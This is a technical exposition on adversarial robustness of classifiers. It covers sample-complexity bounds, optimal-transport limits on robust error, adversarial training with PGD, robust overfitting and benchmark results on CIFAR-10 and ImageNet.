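### When no classifier in H is perfect

In the agnostic setting, a majority vote can have a higher robust error than a random choice among the classifiers. Suppose again that 51 of 101 classifiers are wrong at the same altered input on 40% of the examples, and that there are no other errors. A classifier chosen at random has a robust error of 20.2% on average, but the vote has 40%. Now suppose that half of the affected examples have label 0 and half have label 1. At the altered inputs where the 51 classifiers are wrong, 51 of the 101 output 1 if the label is 0, and 50 do if the label is 1. If we output 1 only when at least 60% of the classifiers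 do, we classify the affected examples with label 0 correctly and those with label 1 incorrectly, so the robust error falls to 20%.

This always works for some threshold. Let b(z) be the share of classifiers that output 1 at z, and consider the rule "output 1 if b(z) ≥ u". On an example with label 0, the rule makes a robust error if u is at most the largest b(z) in U(x). On an example with label 1, it makes one if u is above the smallest b(z). If we draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error is therefore

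max over z in U(x) of |b(z) − y|,

which is exactly the expected loss of a random choice among the classifiers when the adversary picks z before the draw. Averaged over u, the thresholds have the same population robust error as the random choice, so at least one of them does no worse. The factor of 2 disappears. (For the worst group this argument isn't enough, because different groups may need different thresholds.)

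Hanneke and Shaeiri use this to learn in the agnostic setting. Their learner splits the sample into thirds, computes the binomial-bagging share b for each prefix of the sample that ends in the second third, and averages these shares. It then picks the threshold on the average share that gives the lowest robust error on the held-out last third. Each held-out example affects this choice only through one number, the largest or smallest average share in its perturbation set, so picking the threshold is an ordinary threshold problem on a line. In practice, finding that number still requires solving an attack problem against the whole ensemble.

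The resulting classifier ĥ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_D(ĥ) ≤ OPT_D + C · ( √(OPT_D · (d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ),

where C is a constant that depends on neither H nor U nor D. Its value is not given. The bound implies that of the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough, as in ordinary agnostic learning, but it is better when OPT_D is small. For d = 10 and m = 10,000, leaving out C and δ, the excess is about 0.004 if OPT_D = 0.01, whereas the general rate √(d/m) gives 0.032. Montasser's paper also covers the agnostic setting, through the reduction of 2019 to the realizable one, but its margin contains an extra factor of log m.

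### A classifier near the sample optimum

One step of the agnostic proof is also relevant to the difference between the optima. For each example i in a sample of size m, consider the classifiers trained on subsets without i, and let pᵢ be the largest share of them that are wrong at a single point z in U(xᵢ). As before, fix a point zᵢ that attains this share. Now draw a subset A by tossing a fair coin for each example.

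On the examples in A, robust ERM makes no more robust errors than the classifier that attains OPT_S, and each example is in A half of the time. So h_A is wrong at the fixed points of the examples in A at most m · OPT_S/2 times on average. On the examples outside A, it is wrong (1/2) · Σpᵢ times on average. The difference between these two counts is a sum of errors with random signs, and we know how large such a sum can be. On m fixed points H produces at most (em/d)^d patterns, so the bound on Rademacher complexity limits the difference to √(md · ln(em/d)/2) on average. Multiplying everything by 2/m gives

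(1/m) · Σpᵢ ≤ OPT_S + √(2d · ln(em/d)/m).

Hanneke and Shaeiri state this inequality with a tighter last term, an unspecified constant times √(d/m). They then subtract a small amount α from every pᵢ and count only what remains. This replaces the last term with one of order d/(αm), and a suitable choice of α leads to their bound for ĥ.

The following conclusion is a derivation from their inequality and doesn't appear in their paper. Average both sides over all samples of size m. Since the classifiers behind pᵢ never saw example i, the left side becomes the expected population robust error of a random choice among classifiers trained on m − 1 examples. For each training sample, some threshold does at least as well as the random choice. So there is a classifier f, perhaps outside H, with

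R_D(f) ≤ E[OPT_S] + √(2d · ln(em/d)/m).

For d = 10, the last term is 0.126 with 10,000 examples and 0.045 with 100,000. We had the same term for OPT_D − OPT_S without an adversary (k = 1), but here it applies to any perturbation sets, including infinite ones.

The average sample optimum can therefore be far below the robust error of every classifier in H, but when m is large, some classifier, possibly outside H, has a robust error close to that average or lower. For example, when D is uniform on the 300 inputs, samples of 100 examples have an optimum of 0, although every classifier in H has a robust error of 1/3. The rule that always predicts 1 is outside H and has a robust error of 0.

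### Competing against a larger perturbation set

Before 2026, one way to avoid the exponential sample size was to weaken the benchmark. Hassan Ashtiani, Vinayak Pathak and Ruth Urner introduced *tolerant* robust learning in 2023. The adversary still chooses from U(x), but the learner competes with the best classifier in H against a stronger adversary, who chooses from a larger set V(x). If U(x) is a ball of radius ρ, V(x) is typically a ball of radius (1 + λ)ρ for some tolerance λ > 0. Writing OPT_D(V) for the population optimum under V, the goal is

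R_D(ĥ) ≤ OPT_D(V) + ε,

with R_D still measured under U.

How much the tolerance weakens the guarantee depends on D. In the two-point problem, suppose the adversary can shift the inputs 0 and 1 by up to 0.4. The threshold at 0.5 then has no robust errors. With λ = 0.5, the benchmark allows shifts of up to 0.6, and OPT_D(V) = 0.5. A tolerant learner could therefore fail on half of the population and still meet its guarantee. If the data leave a wide margin between the labels, the two optima may be equal, and then the tolerance does not weaken the guarantee.

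According to *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, the best earlier tolerant bound for balls in n dimensions was of the order of

d · (log d + n · log(1 + 1/λ))/ε

in the realizable setting, ignoring δ and further logarithms. With n = 3,072 and λ = 0.1, the bracket is above 7,000. Bagging needs only the order of d/ε examples, with no tolerance and no dependence on n. Tolerance may still allow a simpler learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe tolerant versions of robust ERM that work under additional geometric conditions, as well as "almost proper" learners that work for any H. Fully proper learning remains impossible in general even with tolerance, again for classes of VC dimension 1.

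## What is the lowest robust error that any classifier could have?

From here on, H contains every measurable classifier, so OPT_D depends only on the data and the adversary, and no architecture or training method can achieve a lower robust error. Without an adversary, OPT_D is the *Bayes error*, which is above zero only if the same input can occur with either label. An adversary adds a second source of unavoidable error. Two inputs with different labels *conflict* if their perturbation sets overlap. As in the two-point problem, no classifier is safe on both inputs of a conflicting pair. For norm balls of radius ρ, inputs with different labels conflict when they are at most 2ρ apart.

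### Pairing up the classes

Suppose both labels are equally likely, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the inputs with label 0 and label 1. We pair probability mass from P₀ with equal amounts of mass from P₁, using only conflicting pairs. Let M be the largest share of each class that we can pair in this way. Then

OPT_D = M/2.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves this for all measurable classifiers, and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof for norm balls. Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If moving mass costs 0 between conflicting inputs and 1 otherwise, the lowest cost is C = 1 − M, and the formula becomes OPT_D = (1 − C)/2.

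One half of the proof is a lower bound on the robust error. On a conflicting pair, any classifier's two robust losses add up to at least 1, so they average at least 1/2. This average applies to a share M of the data, so no classifier has a robust error below M/2.

The other half requires a classifier that attains this value. For norm balls, a theorem of Volker Strassen gives the cost as

C = max over sets A of [ P₁(A) − P₀(A widened by 2ρ) ],

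where widening A by 2ρ adds every point within that distance. Take the best A and output 1 within ρ of it and 0 everywhere else. An input in A with label 1 is safe, because the adversary can't move it further than ρ from A. An input with label 0 is in danger only if it lies within 2ρ of A. The robust error is therefore at most (1 − P₁(A))/2 + P₀(A widened by 2ρ)/2, which equals (1 − C)/2. (If no set attains the maximum, sets that come close to it give the same value in the limit.)

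### Two bell curves

Let the inputs with label 0 follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and those with label 1 a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Without an adversary, the best threshold is at 0 and has an error of 2.3%. If the adversary can shift inputs by up to 1, the best pairing moves class 0 up by 1 and class 1 down by 1, then pairs the 31.7% of each class that overlaps. OPT_D is therefore 15.9%, and the threshold at 0 still attains it. At a radius of 2, the adversary can make the two classes identical, and OPT_D reaches 50%. Beyond that radius, a rule that always gives the same label is optimal, and the threshold at 0 has a robust error above 50%. Pydi and Jog point out that the optimal classifier can change abruptly even though OPT_D rises smoothly.

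With more than one reading per input, the adversary can also change which readings are worth using. Suppose each input has one strong reading with mean −2 or 2 and 100 weak ones with mean −0.2 or 0.2, all independent and with standard deviation 1. The adversary may shift each reading by up to 0.2, which is enough to erase the weak readings. From Bhagoji and colleagues' formula for Gaussian data we get:

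| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary (uses all readings) | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Best against the adversary (uses the strong reading only) | 2.3% | 3.6% |

In this example, the lowest robust error any classifier can have, OPT_D, is 3.6%. The classifier that achieves it makes about ten times as many ordinary errors as the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness here comes from the data.

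Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier attains OPT_D if every U(x) is closed and a tiny change in x can't make U(x) jump outwards. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general sufficient conditions and corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the conference paper. There may be several optimal classifiers. In the one-reading example with shifts above 2, "always 0" and "always 1" are both optimal. Uniqueness matters for training, which usually minimizes a more convenient loss in place of the 0-1 loss. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves, under an assumption on the distribution, that minimizing a convex loss is guaranteed to lead to OPT_D only if the optimal classifier is essentially unique.

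### A matching on the sample

On a sample, the mass consists of single examples, and the best pairing is a *maximum matching*: the largest number of conflicting pairs in which no example appears twice. For m examples,

OPT_S = (number of pairs in a maximum matching)/m.

Take six numbers and let the adversary shift each by up to 0.6, so that numbers with different labels conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart:

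| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conflicts with | 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3 | none | none |

The three conflicts are between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Pairing 2 with 3 leaves 1 and 4 without partners, so it shows only that every classifier fails at least once. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 shows that every classifier fails at least twice. The rule that assigns label 1 to inputs of 8 or more fails only on 2 and 4, so OPT_S = 2/6. Without an adversary, some classifier fits the sample perfectly, since all six inputs are different.

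For real images, Bhagoji and colleagues compute the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, mark pairs at most 2ρ apart as conflicts, and run a standard matching algorithm. With 2,000 images per class, there are four million distances to compute. The method requires no training and gives an exact result.

### More than two classes

With three classes, knowing which pairs of perturbation sets overlap is no longer enough to find the lowest robust error. Suppose three equally likely examples of different classes lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the adversary can move each by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ. Each pair of perturbation sets overlaps once ρ reaches 0.5, but all three sets share a point only once ρ reaches about 0.577.

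| Radius | Best single classifier | Best random choice |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.577 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.577 and above | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle row, a single classifier can be right on only one example. A randomized classifier can pick between the two possible classes with equal probability wherever two sets overlap, so it is right on each example half of the time, provided that the adversary chooses z before the random pick. With two classes, randomness never lowers the optimal robust error.

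*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear program to compute the lowest robust error when the classifier may choose labels at random. The program assigns each example a probability of being classified correctly and maximizes the average, requiring only that the probabilities add up to at most 1 over any group of examples from different classes whose perturbation sets share a point. Finding the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard.

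The number of groups can be enormous, so Dai and colleagues also compute lower bounds that ignore the larger groups. They get an upper bound from a version of this argument. If we put the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before everything it conflicts with, the kept examples don't conflict with each other, so some classifier is right on all of them. An example with c conflicts is kept with probability 1/(c + 1). The two bounds are nearly equal at commonly used radii. CIFAR-10 has three million groups of three and ten million groups of four at a Euclidean radius of 3, but including them doesn't change the lower bound.

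### When the sample value is far too low

With coin-toss labels on the whole numbers up to a million, OPT_D was 0.5, but the sample optimum over all classifiers was almost 0. The matching formula shows how slowly the sample optimum rises as the sample grows. If both classes share the million numbers as positions and we draw 500 examples of each class, there are 250,000 pairs with different labels, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a position. The expected number of conflicts is therefore 0.25, and OPT_S averages about 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025. In 78% of samples there is no conflict.

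| Examples per class | 500 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average OPT_S | 0.00025 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Even with ten examples of each class per position, the sample optimum is well below 0.5. With more positions, it would rise even more slowly as the sample grows, and images can contain a great many positions that are too far apart to conflict. If an adversary can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, we can place 16 values between 0 and 1 that are more than 16/255 apart. Ten pixel values then give 16^10 positions, about a trillion, and each additional pixel value multiplies that number by 16.

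### What researchers have computed on images

At the radii for which researchers usually train and test networks, the sample optimum of the standard image datasets is zero:

| Training images | Perturbation | OPT_S | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | Euclidean radius 1.52 and 2.0 | 0 | Dai and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | Euclidean radius 1.0 and 2.0 | 0 | Dai and colleagues |
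| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | Euclidean radius 3 | 0 | Pydi and Jog |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | up to 40/255 per pixel value | 0 | Pydi and Jog |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 7 | almost any change per pixel value below 0.5 | 0 | Bhagoji and colleagues |

The limit of 40/255 is five times the usual 8/255. On MNIST, the lowest possible robust error jumps to 0.5 when the adversary can change each pixel value by up to 0.5, because every image can then become the same uniform grey.

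The zeros occur because training images of different classes are far apart relative to the usual radius. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between the nearest images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, the house-number dataset SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, training images of different classes are more than twice the radius apart, and the smallest distances are three to seven times the radius. Test images are similarly far from training images of other classes. Without conflicts, the maximum matching is empty, so some classifier is robust on the entire training set.

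This is a fact about the training set, and it is much weaker evidence about the population. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, which makes 1.125 billion pairs from different classes. If all ten classes were uniform on the same ten billion positions, a training set of this size would contain no conflict in about nine cases out of ten, yet OPT_D would be 0.9, the error of blind guessing. We know photographs are nothing like this because people can tell cats from dogs, but we could not have learned it from the distances alone.

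Separation also doesn't guarantee that a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each image the label of the closest training image, will classify well. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes well-separated datasets in which an image lies closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class. The rule can be perfectly robust on such a training set and still mislabel new images, even without an attack.

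Pydi and Jog warn that the true optimum may be above zero at large radii, so they also compute it after replacing each training image with a cloud of normally distributed noise centered on that image. With a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes, the optimum for cats and dogs at a Euclidean radius of 3 rises from 0 to at least 0.25. But this noise is extreme. Even if a typical pair of images differed by only 0.1 in each of their 3,072 pixel values, they would be 5.5 apart, and the noise in every pixel value would have a standard deviation of 2.8, nearly three times the range from black to white. The 0.25 bound applies to these noisy images and is weak evidence about photographs.

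A positive sample optimum is far more useful than a zero. With 2,000 images per class, Hoeffding's one-sided bound has a margin of 0.019 at 95% confidence, so a sample optimum of 0.10 would show, at that confidence, that every classifier has a population robust error of at least 8%. PatchCleanser's certified limit of about 38.5% on ImageNet, for patches covering 2% of the image, is also an upper limit on OPT_D for those patches.

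### Estimating a limit from samples

The geometry of the inputs alone sets another kind of limit on robust error. This limit uses the error-region definition, under which the true rule has no robust errors, so it applies only to imperfect classifiers. If a classifier's mistakes form a set of probability α, the adversary succeeds on every input within ρ of that set. Every classifier with an ordinary error of at least α therefore has a robust error no lower than the smallest probability that a set of probability α can have after widening by ρ. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) calls the corresponding highest possible robust accuracy the *intrinsic robustness* of the problem.

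A distribution is *concentrated* if even sets with a small probability grow to cover almost everything when we widen them. For a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, the sets that grow least are those on one side of a flat boundary. Such a set with a probability of 1% grows to 9% when we widen it by a Euclidean distance of 1, and to 75% when we widen it by 3.

Estimating this growth from a sample has the same problem we had with OPT_S. A thousand points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions are typically about 78 apart. If we put a tiny ball around each of ten points, the balls contain 1% of the sample, and increasing their radii by 3 adds no other points. The estimate would be 1%, but the true answer is 75%.

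Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, give an estimation method, prove that it converges to the true value, and apply it to several image benchmarks. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) states that for such an estimate to be reliable, the search must cover only a restricted collection of sets, and both these sets and their widened versions must have low complexity. This resembles the earlier condition that H and its flip sets both have finite VC dimension. But a search over simple sets may miss the set that grows least and so overstate how much error is unavoidable. The collection therefore has to become richer as the sample grows.

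For the transport formula, Pydi and Jog cite bounds from *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (Jog, 2020) on how fast the sample cost approaches C, and leave tightening them as an open problem. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (September 2026) proved central limit theorems for the optimum over all classifiers, including those that choose at random. The theorem for the plain sample optimum describes its fluctuations around its own average, which need not be close to OPT_D. In the example with a million positions and 500 examples per class, OPT_S is at most 0.002 in 99.8% of samples, so it hardly fluctuates, yet it differs from OPT_D by almost 0.5. The theorem for a smoothed version of the sample optimum is instead centred on the corresponding population value. The paper also derives sample-complexity guarantees from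 recent results in statistical optimal transport.

In regression, where the learner predicts a number, assumptions about the true function lead to a sharper answer. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) shows that the best worst-case error is, up to a constant factor, the sum of two terms. The first is the usual error of learning without an adversary, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the largest loss the attack could cause for an ideal predictor, which does not depend on how well the learner has estimated the function. A learner can achieve an error of this order by taking an estimator that is optimal without an adversary and adjusting its predictions for the attack.

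## How large is the gap in trained neural networks?

At the usual perturbation radii, there is a classifier with no robust errors on the CIFAR-10 training images. Large neural networks can come close to this in training, but attacks still make them misclassify many new images.

### Adversarial training

Nobody can run robust ERM exactly on a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with *adversarial training*. They look for parameters θ that make

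Σ max over z in U(xᵢ) of L(θ; z, yᵢ)

small, where L is a smooth loss that gradient methods can handle. In each round, an attack searches U(xᵢ) for a z with a high loss, and the learner then adjusts θ to lower the loss at that z. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random z in U(xᵢ) and repeats the step

z ← z + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to z).

After each step, it clips every pixel value to within ρ of its original value. A typical choice for ρ = 8/255 is ten steps of size α = 2/255.

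The training robust error from this procedure is for one network and, as we saw, can be higher or lower than OPT_S. It is far too low in catastrophic overfitting, an extreme case in which a network trained against a one-step attack becomes robust only to that attack, and PGD can still make it misclassify the training images.

The test robust error estimates the population robust error of that network only. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, not counting errors that the attack misses.

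### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people often train for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling even after the network fits the training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10 they trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates, to a tenth after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%. By the end it had climbed to 51.4%, although the robust loss on the training set kept falling. They found the same pattern on four datasets:

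| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues plot the training errors but don't list them. Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, describes the final robust training error on CIFAR-10 as nearly zero, which makes the final gap between robust training and test error about 51 points. He puts the ordinary test error at only about 4% after ordinary training to zero error on the same dataset.

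The networks at epoch 200 and at the lowest point have the same architecture, so both belong to H. The final network therefore has an excess robust error of at least 8.2 points, as far as the attack can measure. The other 43 points of the gap could be further excess error or a difference between the optima, and we can't separate the two using the learning curves.

The rise in robust error doesn't show up in ordinary test error, which fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, but it can be detected with a small validation set. In an experiment with a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint that was most robust on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they got by choosing the best checkpoint on the test set itself.

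None of the other remedies they tried, used alone, did better than this *early stopping*. At the end of training, two kinds of penalty on large weights gave errors of 53.0% and 55.2%, masking random patches of the training images gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. In 2019, a method called TRADES was reported to reach 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% when stopped early, while the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% when it ran to the end.

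Extra data helped more. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled, the lowest robust test error fell to 40.2%. The severe overfitting also disappeared, but the error fluctuated so much from epoch to epoch that it averaged 47.1% over the last five.

### Robust accuracy today

The standard leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks networks by their test accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists these as the most robust:

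| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The latest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The exact figures depend on the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computation by using a quarter of the test images and three attacks instead of four, and reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

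Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from artificial training images. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% robust accuracy for a 2023 network trained partly on images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images, and used the results to reach 73.71%. This rise in accuracy means that population robust error fell, which is what ultimately matters. But RobustBench doesn't record training errors, so we can't tell from it how much the extra images narrowed the train-test gap.

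If AutoAttack finds nearly all the errors of the best CIFAR-10 network, some classifier has a population robust error of about 25%. The older network that Rice and colleagues trained to the end is then at least 26 points above the lowest possible robust error. So at least half of its 51-point gap comes from the choice of network and training rather than from a limit set by the data.

It is less clear whether the remaining 25% can be eliminated. The 2024 scaling study predicts that robust accuracy will level off no matter how much computation is used in training, and finds that people also misclassify many of the altered images that its best network gets wrong. It concludes that some of these images are invalid, because the alteration has destroyed what the label refers to. A classifier that classified images as people do would still make these errors, and removing them requires a better choice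 of U(x).

### Why an attack can make learning need more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that an adversary can greatly increase the number of examples needed to learn, even when the data follow a simple distribution. Let θ be a vector that the learner doesn't know, with each of its n coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each example has a label y, which is −1 or 1, and an input equal to yθ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where σ is proportional to n^(1/4).

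Without an adversary, a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ over the m training examples. On a new example, y(w·x) has a mean of about n and a standard deviation of about σ · √n · √(1 + σ²/m). For m = 1 and σ = n^(1/4)/2, the standard deviation is about n/4 when n is large, so the mean is four standard deviations above zero and the error is about 0.003%. The prediction is reliable even though each coordinate of w is mostly noise, because it combines all n coordinates.

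The adversary can now shift every coordinate by up to ρ. After m examples, the learner's best estimate of a coordinate of θ typically has size √(m/(m + σ²)), or about √m/σ if m is small. If ρ is larger than the estimate in every coordinate, the adversary can subtract the estimates from an input with label 1 and add them to one with label −1. Given what the learner knows, the two labels then produce the same distribution of inputs, so the learner can only guess. To prevent this, √m/σ must be of order ρ, so m must be of order ρ²σ², which is of order ρ²√n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can do better than this by more than a logarithmic factor.

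With ρ = 0.5, we can calculate how many examples the averaging rule needs for an error of at most 1%, treating large sums as equal to their averages:

| Coordinates n | Examples, no adversary | Examples, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 | 59 |
| 100 million | 1 | 507 |

A learner that knew θ would have almost zero robust error in all three rows, so the extra examples are needed only to estimate θ more precisely.

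Hanneke and Shaeiri point out the contrast between this result and their 2026 result that robustness needs no extra data. Both are correct, but they make different comparisons. The 2026 guarantee has to hold for every distribution, so it compares the hardest distribution without an adversary to the hardest one with an adversary. Linear classifiers without a threshold on a million coordinates have a VC dimension of one million, so for ε = 0.01 the worst case requires on the order of 100 million examples, with or without an adversary. Schmidt and colleagues instead fix one distribution that is extremely easy without an adversary. The attack raises the number of examples needed from 1 to 59, still far below 100 million. A practitioner whose problem is easy without an attack may well need much more data to train a robust classifier.

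### When more data widens another gap

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel compares networks with the same architecture and finds that the robust ones are less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

It seems natural to expect that more data would close this gap, but Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that it can do the opposite. They study the ordinary population loss of a robustly trained model minus that of a standard model, which is different from all three of the differences we have been tracking. Their Gaussian model resembles the one above. (They cite Schmidt and colleagues' requirement as order n, but the correct order is √n.)

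Take a single coordinate with mean y and standard deviation 2, a weight w between −1 and 1, and the loss −ywx. The standard learner sets w to 1 if the average of yᵢxᵢ is positive and to −1 if it is negative. The robust learner does the same if the average is more than ρ away from zero. Otherwise it sets w = 0, because the adversary could reverse the sign of the average. The expected difference in ordinary loss is:

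| Examples m | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| ρ = 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.999 |

With few examples, both learners often get the sign wrong, so they do about equally badly. As data accumulate, the standard learner improves first. The average settles near 1, so for ρ = 0.8 the robust learner eventually uses the coordinate too and catches up. For ρ = 1.2 it ends up ignoring the coordinate for good, and the difference grows towards 1. (The formula published by Chen and colleagues gives a limit of 2, which would require the robust learner to choose w = −1. But w = 0 has a lower robust loss.)

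If ρ is below the mean μ of the coordinate, they prove that the difference keeps growing at least until m reaches

max(1.5, 2 ln(1/(1 − ρ/μ))) · (σ/μ)²,

which is about 13 in our example. The closer ρ is to μ, the longer the growth lasts.

It's hard to say which of the two cases is closer to photographs. Among the robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, average ordinary accuracy rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those from 2024. But architectures and training methods changed along with the data, so we can't attribute the improvement to data alone.

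### Networks and the worst group

In large networks, too, the worst-group error on the training set can be a poor guide to the worst-group error in the population. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied this in 2020 with ordinary loss and no attacks. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), gives more weight to groups with a high training loss, much like the outer loop of Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm. One task was to predict from a photograph of a person's face whether they have blond hair, and blond men were the rarest group.

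With the usual mild penalty on large weights, models trained by ordinary training and by group DRO both classified practically every training image correctly in every group. On the worst group's test images, both were right only about 41% of the time. The lowest achievable worst-group error on the training sample was therefore close to zero and uninformative about the population. Group DRO also had no group to prioritize, since no group had a noticeably higher training error than the others.

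With a much stronger penalty, however, Group DRO reached about 93% accuracy on the worst group in training and 87% in testing, whereas ordinary training with the same penalty reached only about 38% in testing. The penalty keeps the network from memorizing the small group, so the training error on that group is again a usable estimate of its test error, and the reweighting can use the errors that remain.

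In 2022, two papers reported simpler methods that do about as well as group DRO. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained on equal numbers of examples from each group. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that it is often enough to retrain just the last layer of an ordinary network on balanced data. These results also concern ordinary loss, so they don't show how well the models would do on the worst group under attack.

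### Competing explanations

The complexity bounds for networks are far too loose to explain the robust train-test gap, so researchers have looked for other causes. One candidate is a lack of *capacity*, where the network is too small to fit the data smoothly. A smooth function has a small Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness". For a broad family of distributions with noisy labels, a model needs on the order of mn parameters to fit m examples with n coordinates each while keeping L bounded. For CIFAR-10, mn is about 154 million, 14 times the size of ResNet-18. A smaller network would have to change its output sharply near some training images, which an attacker could exploit.

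The experiments by Rice and colleagues only partly support this. Wider networks had lower robust test errors, both at the best epoch and at the end of training. But the error rose late in training at every width they tried, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust error on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this question for the squared loss. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance ν, and a function with Lipschitz constant L has an ordinary training loss of r. No function can have a population loss below ν, with or without an attack. On the training set, an attack of Euclidean radius ρ can raise the loss to (√r + Lρ)² at most. The robust train-test gap is therefore at least

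ν − (√r + Lρ)².

For ν = 0.1, r = 0, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.09, so a function that fits noisy labels smoothly must have a robust gap. The bound attributes this gap to fitting noise. It falls as ρ grows, from 0.1 at ρ = 0, so it doesn't explain why an attack would make the gap larger.

More and colleagues then derive how large L has to be. If they measure complexity over all functions with a given L, the answer is of order m^(1/n), the same as without an adversary. For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, which hardly constrains a network. The radius ρ affects their bound on L only when they restrict the class to functions with a small error. That class is a closer match to trained networks, but the result is still a bound on L and doesn't predict the gap of any particular network.

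In a second line of work, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that networks that fit the training set under attack need not do badly on new inputs, provided that the data are of high quality, the classes are well separated and ρ is small. Under these conditions, infinitely many networks have both an adversarial training error close to zero and a low population robust error. If the target function is smooth enough, the number of parameters only has to be proportional to the number of examples. Their abstract also calls a "robust generalization gap" inevitable, but the term there refers to how much a network's population robust error exceeds its ordinary population error, not to a train-test gap.

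The proof constructs the good networks directly and doesn't show that training would find them. Robust overfitting suggests that training often doesn't find them, which points to the training procedure as a cause. Tian examines the procedure's *stability*, meaning how much the trained network changes if we replace one training example. A stable procedure has a small train-test gap because no single example can affect the result much. Tian attributes robust overfitting under PGD to the sign function in its update step. Suppose two nearly identical networks have gradients of 0.001 and −0.001 at some pixel value. With α = 2/255, PGD moves this value up by 2/255 for one network and down by the same amount for the other. The two networks can therefore train on quite different images, which makes them differ more. Tian shows that similar problems affect a wider class of iterative attacks, so replacing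 the sign function may not be enough.

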